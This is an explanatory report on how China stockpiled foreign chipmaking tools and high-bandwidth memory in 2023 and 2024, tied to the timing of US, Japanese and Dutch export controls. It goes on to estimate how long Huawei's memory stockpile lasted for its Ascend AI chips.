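# China's stockpiling of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and 2024, and the timing of export controls

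## What the export controls covered and when they took effect

In 2023 and 2024 Chinese companies bought unusually large amounts of foreign chipmaking tools, which make chips on silicon wafers, and foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Over the same period, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands tightened their limits on tool sales to China, and at the end of 2024 the United States also restricted HBM sales. Much of the buying was legal because it came before the relevant limit took effect. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that the delay between the first signs of a control and its effective date let Chinese firms stockpile, and that this significantly reduced the controls' impact. Judging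 that argument requires knowing what each rule covered and when it took effect, which differed between tools and memory and from one government to another.

### Why the tools and the memory are chokepoints

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer in many layers. For each one, deposition machines lay down a thin film, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and inspection machines check for faults. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. Among American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strongest in deposition and etching, and KLA in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes deposition and etching machines, along with most of the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive resist and develops the printed pattern. For several years China got over 60% of its imported tools from the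 Netherlands, the United States and Japan, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. The tools are a chokepoint, meaning a product that a country needs and that only a few foreign firms can supply.

Lithography is the tightest bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese fabs rely instead on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints with light shone through a film of water. By printing a single layer in several passes (multipatterning), a fab can make finer features than one exposure allows. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, reached the 7-nanometre node this way. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing; a smaller number means denser, more advanced chips.) The extra passes require more deposition, etching and measurement,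 so immersion machines are of limited use without the tools for those steps.

An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, which leaves an expensive chip idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Its makers stack memory chips vertically, connect them with wires that run through the silicon, and place the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Allen cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, bought its HBM from the same suppliers, mainly Samsung.

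An AI chip made in China therefore needs both foreign tools for the processor and foreign stacks for the memory, and a shortage of either delays production. Tools are better to stockpile than HBM because a tool can make chips for years, as long as its owner can keep it running, while a stack of HBM can be used in only one AI chip. Tools can also make memory, so the United States restricted equipment for producing HBM at the same time as HBM itself.

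### How a control works

The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. They require the seller to apply for a licence, so they are not strictly bans, and the bureau states in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it expects to refuse. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau applied that presumption to most applications but promised case-by-case review of tools for fabs in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or allied countries.

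A country-wide control requires a licence for sales to any buyer in China, and the bureau uses it for tools that serve only advanced chips. An end-user control applies only to named buyers or stated uses, chiefly through the Entity List, the bureau's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy. End-user controls cover many more tools, most of which can make both old and new nodes. Their weakness is that an exporter has to know who the buyer really is and what the machine will do. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others kept getting American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's strongest maker of ordinary memory chips and a likely future maker of HBM, was not on the Entity List when the December 2024 rule came out.

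The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. Washington can require a licence for Korean memory because Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to listed types of foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one chip from a fab that uses American equipment. The bureau presumes that any chip comes from such a fab.

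A large exemption generally waives these licence requirements for tools shipped from listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the ground that their governments can control the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list. Washington alone could therefore decide when the HBM controls took effect, but the timing of tool controls also depended on The Hague and Tokyo. If they acted later than Washington, buyers could still buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron in the meantime.

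### The rules and their dates

Six rules mattered for the two stockpiles.

| Rule | First public sign | Publication | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 2022 | Speeches at the bureau's 2022 annual conference | 7 October 2022 (Federal Register, 13 October) | In stages: 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 |
| Japan, 2023 | Late January 2023, deal with the US and the Netherlands | 23 May 2023 (draft, 31 March) | 23 July 2023 |
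| Netherlands, 2023 | Late January 2023, the same deal | 30 June 2023 (letter to parliament, 8 March) | 1 September 2023 |
| US, October 2023 (tools) | No clear date | 17 October 2023 (Federal Register, 25 October) | 17 November 2023 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | 17 October 2023, US rule on the same machines | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 |
| US, December 2024 | Late July 2024, press report on HBM | 2 December 2024 (Federal Register, 5 December) | 2 December 2024; compliance on HBM and most tool provisions due 31 December |

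The first column is the least certain, because buyers learn much less from a conference speech or press report than from a published rule, and a shrewd buyer may not need either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that officials had signalled more controls in speeches during 2022. Even so, the October 2022 rule was nearly a surprise. Its tool controls took effect on the day of its release, and the bureau skipped the usual comment period because it considered the matter urgent. It took comments afterwards, so buyers knew that revisions might follow, but not when or what they would be. The revised tool rule came out on 17 October 2023 and took effect 30 days later, according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), issued to investors that day.

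Two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, announced their controls months before they took effect. Japan published a draft covering 23 types of tool for comment on 31 March 2023, according to CISTEC (2023), a Japanese centre for export-control information. Japan's trade ministry issued the final order on 23 May, effective 23 July (METI, 2023). The Dutch government told parliament of its plan on 8 March, and ASML warned the same day in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the plan would take time to become law, a process that took nearly six months. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher presented the advance notice as a benefit because it gave companies time to adapt, though it gave their Chinese customers the same time.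 Japan's controls took effect about nine and a half months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after it.

The Dutch export order took effect on 1 September 2023, but ASML could keep shipping its best immersion machines to China until the end of the year. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identified these machines as the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and its successors, and noted that the company could apply for licences before the order took effect. In Global Times' *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023), the company confirmed that it held the Dutch licences it needed for these shipments. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported the same and added that ASML did not expect to receive such licences from January 2024.

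Shortly before the year ended, the Dutch government partially revoked a licence for two of the models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), this affected "a small number of customers in China". The licences otherwise remained valid, and restricted machines could lawfully be shipped to China until almost fifteen months after the first American rule. Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024) reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had told investors there would be no licences for the NXT:2000i and later models in 2024.

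The Dutch rule of 2024 took effect one day after publication, as the table shows, but it came as little surprise. The United States had claimed authority over the two older immersion machines it covered, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in October 2023. US parts normally bring a foreign product under American rules only if they exceed a set share of its value, usually 25%, but the bureau cut that share to zero for this class of machine. It applied the license requirement only to a limited number of advanced fabs. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the 2024 change meant applying for licenses from the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stressed that the rule was not an export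 ban and that officials would decide case by case.

For HBM, the first sign in the table is a Reuters report in late July 2024, about five months before sellers had to comply on 31 December. The bureau deliberately included the last four weeks to give exporters time to classify their goods. The warning period was arguably longer. Allen notes that CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM in February 2024, soon after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target.

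### Which memory the December 2024 rule covered

The December 2024 rule restricted HBM country-wide, which neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rules had done. It requires a licence for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes (GB) per second per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined this density as the rate at which a stack, or the package that holds it, moves data in GB per second, divided by its area in square millimetres. According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that a chip designer could not escape the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

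The country-wide control applies to HBM above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Allen puts the threshold at 3.3, which is the rule's ceiling for a licence exception. Below 3.3, a supplier headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries may ship HBM to China without applying for a licence if the sale meets several conditions. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, the stacks must go straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip must generally stay under the separate limits for AI chips. A stack of 100 square millimetres, for example, is controlled above 200 GB per second and cannot qualify for the exception at 330 or above.

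The two readings differ little in practice. Allen reports that officials meant to keep allowing HBM2, which dates from 2016, into China for uses other than AI while blocking anything newer. For a buyer like Huawei, which wanted memory for AI chips, the lower figure matters because all HBM on the market needed a licence, and the bureau's default was to refuse. The control covers only memory sold on its own. Stacks already inside a finished processor follow the rules for that processor, so Nvidia could then still sell China its H20 chip, which contains HBM.

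### Huawei's stockpile before the 2020 rules

Chinese buyers had stockpiled before. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. By then, according to CSIS, Huawei had stockpiled enough critical US chips to last several years. The CSIS account gives no quantities and does not name the chips, so the episode is better evidence that the tactic was familiar than of how much it achieved. But the stockpiling was publicly known, so any official who drafted a control after 2020 had reason to expect that Chinese firms would use advance warning to stockpile.

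## Chipmaking tools: what China bought in 2023 and 2024

China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking tools in 2023, 14% more than in 2022, while its imports of all goods fell 5.5%, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*, which relies on Bloomberg's analysis of customs data. Only the 2021 total was higher. The 2023 total could reflect a rush to buy before export controls took effect or simply a busy year for factory construction, so it matters when the machines arrived.

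Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, and Chinese firms imported nearly $5 billion of tools in June and July. Imports around the deadline therefore averaged about $2.5 billion a month, less than the year's monthly average of $3.3 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same goods.

The Dutch deadline fits the idea of a rush much better. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), the economist Sander Tordoir attributed several months of surging Dutch imports to Chinese purchases of ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". December 2023 was the last month in which ASML could ship its best immersion machines to China. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that imports of Dutch lithography equipment that month rose almost 1,000% from a year earlier, to $1.1 billion. The percentage is so high partly because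 the base was only about $100 million. Tordoir put the price of one machine at tens of millions of euros, so a handful of machines would account for all the imports in December 2022. But $1.1 billion is a third of what China spent on all imported tools in an average month of 2023, and it would have been more if ASML had not cancelled some shipments at Washington's request.

Buying stayed high after the deadline passed. Chinese firms imported nearly $26 billion of tools between January and July 2024, more than in the same months of 2021, the previous high. IBS Electronics' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Imports Hit a Record High* (2024) noted that buyers had turned to less advanced equipment as the controls tightened. TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) cites customs figures of $47.1 billion in imports for the full year, including $14.3 billion from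 Japan.

Subtracting one figure from the other leaves about $21 billion for August to December 2024. The monthly pace rose from $3.7 billion to $4.2 billion in those months, when the Dutch extended their licence requirement and Washington prepared its December rule. Some of the increase is seasonal. TrendForce reports that more than a quarter of the year's imports from Japan usually arrive in the fourth quarter.

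### What the toolmakers sold

The surge was just as large in the toolmakers' accounts. In the April to June quarter of 2024, China made up 49% of ASML's system sales, about 50% of Tokyo Electron's equipment sales and 39% of Lam Research's revenue. At Applied Materials, whose quarter ended a month later, China's share was 32%.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained fuller data from these four companies and KLA. Their combined revenue from China was $38 billion in their 2024 fiscal years, up 66% from 2022, and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue.

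The $38 billion and the $47.1 billion customs total measure different things, so the first is not part of the second and the difference between them is not meaningful. Customs officials count machines from every foreign maker as they cross the border, by calendar year. The committee counted the revenue of five firms, which make an estimated 80–85% of the world's tools, and included maintenance and other services, which may not involve a shipment. It also added up fiscal years that end in different months and converted euros and yen at fixed rates, which keeps currency swings out of the growth figures but makes the dollar amounts approximate.

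Trade data by country also understate American firms' sales to China, because these firms build many of their tools abroad. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compared the China sales of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA with all US exports of chipmaking tools to China. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. US export data for 2024 would therefore leave out about two-thirds of American firms' sales to China.

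State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China. Five Chinese companies that Washington had already restricted or later restricted were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. They were SMIC's Beijing operation, the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three companies that the House Select Committee on the CCP ties to Huawei. CXMT, whose tools matter for China's own production of HBM, bought from four of the five toolmakers.

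### From the NXT:2100i to the NXT:1980i

ASML's sales are the clearest example of Chinese buyers adapting to export controls. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero because the Dutch government had stopped licensing their export. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled over the same period, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

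China's share of ASML's lithography machines, counted in units, more than doubled in two years:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (older, without the film of water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, so China's 59% share was roughly 250 machines. China's share of revenue was only 36%, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more than its other systems.

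The Dutch rule stopped sales of the machines it covered, which were better than the NXT:1980i. According to the committee, the restricted models can work at nodes as small as 5 nanometres and in some cases 3, probably with a lower yield (fewer working chips per wafer). The NXT:1980i suits 28-nanometre production and can reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning, though so far with much lower efficiency and yield. The rule therefore left Chinese firms a way to make 7-nanometre chips, but with lower quality and output.

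The buyers of the NXT:1980i purportedly wanted it for older nodes, and many probably did. But the same machine can also make advanced chips, so the rule has the usual weakness of end-user controls. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, proposes controlling lithography tools by what they can produce, with a presumption of denial for all of China.

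Buyers also had reason to think that the NXT:1980i would be restricted next, because the US rule of October 2023 already covered a version of it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*. The 2024 orders could therefore have been a substitute for better machines, a precaution against the next rule, or both, and the order figures can't distinguish between these motives.

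By October 2026 China had 343 immersion DUV machines, including 270 ASML scanners capable of 7-nanometre production, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). *Großeinkauf* (2026), from the German news site WinFuture, also reports that China has built up a stock of hundreds of ASML machines over recent years. These totals cover all the machines China owns, so they don't show how many it bought in 2023 and 2024 or how many are idle.

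China has a large stock of capable machines but does not yet make advanced chips in large numbers. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours much tighter controls, finds that China's capacity at advanced logic nodes (16/14 nanometres and below, the kind used for processors) has grown only a little since the United States listed SMIC in 2020. China's share of world production has risen at older nodes instead.

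### Sales to companies that Washington had already restricted

The three governments eventually aligned their country-wide controls on the most advanced tools, but not their controls on named buyers. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling to many companies that American firms could supply only under licence.

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of the sale, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together sold them $786 million, down 56% from about $1.8 billion in 2022. Over the same period, the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled.

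The House Select Committee on the CCP counts a company as restricted if it appears on any of three lists, but only the Entity List governs exports. The other two are a Treasury list that bars certain investments and a Defense Department list of companies with military links. The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleges none. ASML has no real American rival in lithography, so its figure does not represent business taken from US competitors. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three US firms, so its $1.23 billion is better evidence that an ally's company filled the gap left by US firms, although some of those sales might have gone to Tokyo Electron anyway.

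Allied lag, the time between a US control and the matching Dutch or Japanese one, explains only part of the $4.2 billion. The lag ended for the machines that the Netherlands and Japan controlled country-wide in 2023. But for most sales to listed companies, no matching control came in 2024, because neither government had adopted a rule as broad as the US one. Faster action by the two governments would have helped only if they had also agreed to cover the same buyers.

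The same data show the effect of delays in US listings. For two of the American firms, companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025 provided 20% of worldwide revenue in 2024, but companies already listed when they bought provided only 2%. The corresponding figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron were 19% and 9%. An American listing therefore cut American sales sharply once it applied, but a great deal of equipment had already gone to companies that were listed later. SwaySure and Pengxinxu, for example, were listed only in December 2024. Early figures for 2025 show ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed companies below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level.

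### Whether the buying was stockpiling

Strictly, a stockpile consists of tools that a firm buys before it needs them. Sales figures alone cannot show whether firms did this, because a machine adds the same amount to sales whether the fab installs it on arrival or leaves it in a crate.

The best evidence for stockpiling comes from the sellers. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. The following month, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS says these remarks effectively confirm that many tools had not yet been installed, and concludes that Chinese firms were most likely buying tools earlier than they otherwise would have. The executives knew their customers' factories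 well and had no obvious reason to tell investors to expect lower sales. But CSIS reports no count of idle machines, and the remarks also covered spare parts, which any careful fab keeps in reserve.

The chip market in 2023 also suggests stockpiling, though less strongly. The Taipei Times reported that China's imports of finished chips fell 15.4% that year, the steepest drop on record, so Chinese fabs were buying more tools when demand for chips looked poor. But a government that wants to replace imported chips might well do that without intending to stockpile.

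Expansion at older nodes is the main rival explanation for the surge, and considerable evidence supports it. Worldwide tool sales fell 11% year on year in the third quarter of 2023. The industry association SEMI attributed the fall to softening chip demand but singled out China for its strong spending on mature nodes. CSIS itself judges that China would probably have pursued a massive expansion of chip production whatever Washington did. It also finds that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, so part of the surge continued a trend that began well before the rules of 2022 and 2023.

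The two explanations are compatible. A company that plans a 28-nanometre fab for 2026 and expects new controls in 2025 has good reason to order in 2024 the machines it would otherwise have bought later.

Weak demand elsewhere accounts for some of the rise in China's share, but most of it came from increased Chinese buying. Based on the committee's percentages, China provided about $23 billion, or 25%, of the five toolmakers' revenue in 2022. The toolmakers' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion that year to just under $60 billion in 2024. If those sales had stayed level, China's share in 2024 would have been about 36% instead of 39%.

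ASML told investors in 2023 that most of its shipments to China were filling a backlog of orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could now meet because other customers had postponed deliveries. This is a good reason not to treat every shipment in late 2023 as a reaction to the Dutch announcement that March. It is weaker evidence against stockpiling in general, since customers who ordered in 2022 may also have been thinking about future controls. The backlog also explains little about the NXT:1980i, because orders for it rose in 2024.

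### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Tool spending in China fell just 0.5% in 2025, to $49.3 billion. It should have fallen further if Chinese firms had merely moved their purchases forward. SEMI did note, in its review of the fourth quarter of 2024, that Chinese investment in tools had started to subside, but SEMI (2026) attributed the 2025 spending to continued investment in mature nodes and some advanced capacity. Imports from Japan slipped 2.9% in the first half of 2025 but were growing again by the second quarter, and SEMI (2025) reported a notable rise in shipments to China in the third quarter.

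China's share of world tool sales fell from 42% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, according to regional figures from SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association. Sales outside China grew by about 27% that year, led by Taiwan, where they rose 90%. In the first quarter of 2026, sales to China were 7% higher than a year before, at $11 billion, but they made up 30% of a much larger world total (SEAJ, 2026).

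ASML's experience matches this. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times. But its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still describes Chinese demand as strong and expects new fabs to support it in 2027 and beyond. China's share can fall while its demand holds steady if the world market is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) reported that worldwide tool sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier.

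The absence of a slump is evidence against the 2023 and 2024 purchases being mostly a reserve. If Chinese fabs had several years' worth of tools in storage, they would have had little reason to spend another $49 billion in 2025. A smaller stockpile is still quite plausible, and two things could have hidden the drop in sales that should follow it. The AI boom raised demand for chips everywhere and may have given Chinese fabs a use for machines they had bought early. The threat of new controls also never went away. In October 2026 ASML was arguing against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict its DUV sales to China, and buyers who expect another rule next year have a reason to keep buying early.

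Competition from Chinese toolmakers further complicates the test, because it lowers foreign sales whether or not anyone has a stockpile. Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 35% of the tools installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Its share of Chinese firms' spending on new equipment was about 23%, according to a South Korean newspaper report (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). Some of any fall in foreign toolmakers' sales would therefore be a permanent loss to local rivals, and only the rest could be due to purchases that Chinese buyers had made early. SEMI (2026) forecast in July that growth in China would moderate that year after recent years of high investment, but that China would remain the largest market for tools through 2028.

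## High-bandwidth memory: what China bought in 2024 and how long it lasted

Chinese fabs bought tools from several foreign suppliers over two years. Chinese buyers of HBM relied mostly on Samsung, and by one estimate they received more than half of their stockpile in the last four weeks before the American deadline. Each HBM stack goes into only one chip, so it is also possible to estimate when the stockpile ran out.

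### When the buying began

The Reuters article *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported on 6 August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. Reuters had first reported about a week earlier that an HBM control was coming. The rule followed on 2 December, with full compliance due on 31 December.

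Allen, writing for CSIS, ties the rush to the July leak and notes that massive stockpiling was under way by early August. But Yang and colleagues' sources said Chinese firms had been buying more since early 2024. One source said China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, before the leak.

If they are right, the warning time was ten or eleven months instead of five. Washington had announced nothing about HBM in early 2024, but American commentators already expected it to be restricted next, so better secrecy would have shortened the warning time without removing it. Slow rule-making lengthened it. At the time of the leak, officials planned to publish the package in August, but they did not publish it until December.

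Some of the early buying probably met ordinary demand. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Most were the 910B, which uses four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so that year's chips alone needed about 2 million stacks.

Samsung was also the obvious seller. Micron had held back from selling HBM to China since 2023, SK Hynix was concentrating on newer generations, and American AI companies had booked most of the other makers' capacity. Chinese buyers mainly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip designers.

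China seems to have bought far more HBM in 2024 than it used. *Export Controls and HBM*, by the analyst Ray Wang, put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue that year at 20%, but estimated that Chinese AI chips accounted for only 1% of the HBM used worldwide. If China had used everything it bought from Samsung, a fifth of Samsung's sales would have amounted to no more than 1% of the world market, and Samsung's total share could have been only about 5%. But Samsung was a major supplier, and together with SK Hynix it held more than 90% of the market. Revenue and usage are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that China stored many of the stacks it bought.

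### Thirteen million stacks

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at 13 million stacks and attributed all of them to Huawei (Patel, Nishball and Xie 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). In September, Patel and colleagues gave the same total for China as a whole. They estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million between the rule's publication and the compliance deadline.

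Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks. Dividing by eight shows what each part of the stockpile could supply, before any losses in assembly:

| Purchases | Stacks | Enough for (910C chips) | What would have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, after publication | 7 million | 875,000 | A rule that took effect on publication |
| Samsung, before publication | 4.4 million | 550,000 | An earlier decision |
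| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million | 200,000 | Probably an earlier decision |
| Total | 13 million | About 1.6 million | |

The final month's purchases could thus supply more chips than the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. They also equal three and a half years of CXMT's production at the rate SemiAnalysis expected for 2026, 2 million stacks a year.

A rule that took effect on the day of its release would have stopped at most 7 million stacks, because buyers who knew this in advance would have tried to take delivery sooner. The other 6 million stacks had probably been sold by 2 December, so only an earlier decision could have stopped them. A ban in August 2024, when officials first planned to publish the rule, would have stopped the final rush and all the autumn deliveries. It is unclear how much arrived in the autumn, and even in August Yang and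 colleagues' sources found the size of the stockpile hard to estimate.

### How solid the figure of 7 million is

The figure of 7 million stacks matters most for judging the four-week compliance period, and it is the least certain of the three numbers. Patel and colleagues place these sales in the month between announcement and enforcement, but then write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If Samsung shipped the 7 million evenly from October to December, it shipped only about 2.3 million after the rule came out, enough for 290,000 chips. Buyers probably hurried as the deadline approached, so the number shipped after the announcement was probably between 2.3 million and 7 million.

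The likely cost is another reason to be cautious about the figure of 7 million stacks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies computing for AI, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte when it estimates how much HBM smugglers brought into China. At that price, 7 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each would have cost about $1.7 billion. Wang cites a figure of about $4 billion for worldwide HBM sales in all of 2023. The market grew quickly in 2024 and HBM2E may have been cheaper, so sales on this scale were possible. But Samsung would probably have had to draw on inventory as well as that month's production.

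The two estimates of China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue, 30% for the first half of 2024 and 20% for the full year, cannot settle the question. Taken literally, they imply that the share fell in the second half, when the rush should have raised it, but Wang was writing in December, before Samsung could have reported a surge that month. Samsung's total HBM output for the quarter and Korean customs data for December would be a much better test.

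SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both give a figure of 13 million stacks, but their agreement adds little confidence in it, because Epoch AI took that number as a starting point and did not count the stacks separately. Epoch AI also dates the whole stockpile to the last few months of 2024, which conflicts with the reports of heavy buying earlier in the year.

### How much of the stockpile Huawei used in 2025

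Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs, and rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but it relies on SemiAnalysis for several other inputs, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

Making 200,000 910Cs a year would take 1.6 million HBM stacks. If Huawei held 80% of the 13 million, as Epoch AI assumes, its share would have lasted more than six years at that rate. Yet Patel and colleagues report that by September 2025 Chinese negotiators were asking Washington to relax the HBM controls and had not asked for lithography machines. Huawei may have made far more than 200,000 chips, or its stockpile may have been far smaller than SemiAnalysis believes. China may also have been planning ahead, or have wanted newer memory than it had in store.

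Production capacity supports the higher estimates. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC needed only a small share of its advanced capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei also had over 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, which it had obtained through another company in violation of export controls. The HBM stockpile would have gone into far fewer finished chips without these dies.

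In Epoch AI's model, Huawei starts with 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 it makes about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain 6.1 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails during assembly, which raises the number used to 7.6 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs at the same failure rate.

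Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that a Samsung distributor, CoAsia Electronics, was selling HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company. Faraday had the memory packaged with a cheap processor. The rule did not cover memory inside such a package, and Chinese buyers could remove the stacks, which the assemblers had apparently attached with weak solder. By September, SemiAnalysis believed that public exposure had ended this trade. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory let Huawei save enough of its old stock to make another 150,000 chips in 2026, but calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

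### How Huawei kept making chips in 2026

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected China's foreign HBM to run short by the end of 2025 and Ascend production to collapse. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs unless it found more foreign memory. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited HBM.

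Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is five times higher, at 1.5 million chips. That agrees with a Wall Street Journal report, which Epoch AI cites, of what Huawei itself expects to ship. Half of the total would use no HBM:

| Source of memory | Chip | Expected number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| The old stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
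| HBM made in China | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The two forecasts predict similar numbers of chips using Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects 240,000, just below SemiAnalysis's range, but its chips would use about half as much of CXMT's expected supply as SemiAnalysis's because the 950DT needs only four stacks. Most of the difference between the totals comes from the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory as an alternative and judged it unsuitable for running leading AI models at scale.

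Huawei got around this problem by making the 950PR for the first of the two stages in which an AI model answers a question. The model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the reply piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. The 950PR's memory can hold as much as the 910C's but delivers data only half as fast. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can handle the second stage. The 950PR therefore makes up for part of the shortage, but 750,000 of them are not equivalent to 750,000 chips with HBM.

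Epoch AI measures total computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. This measure covers only arithmetic, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

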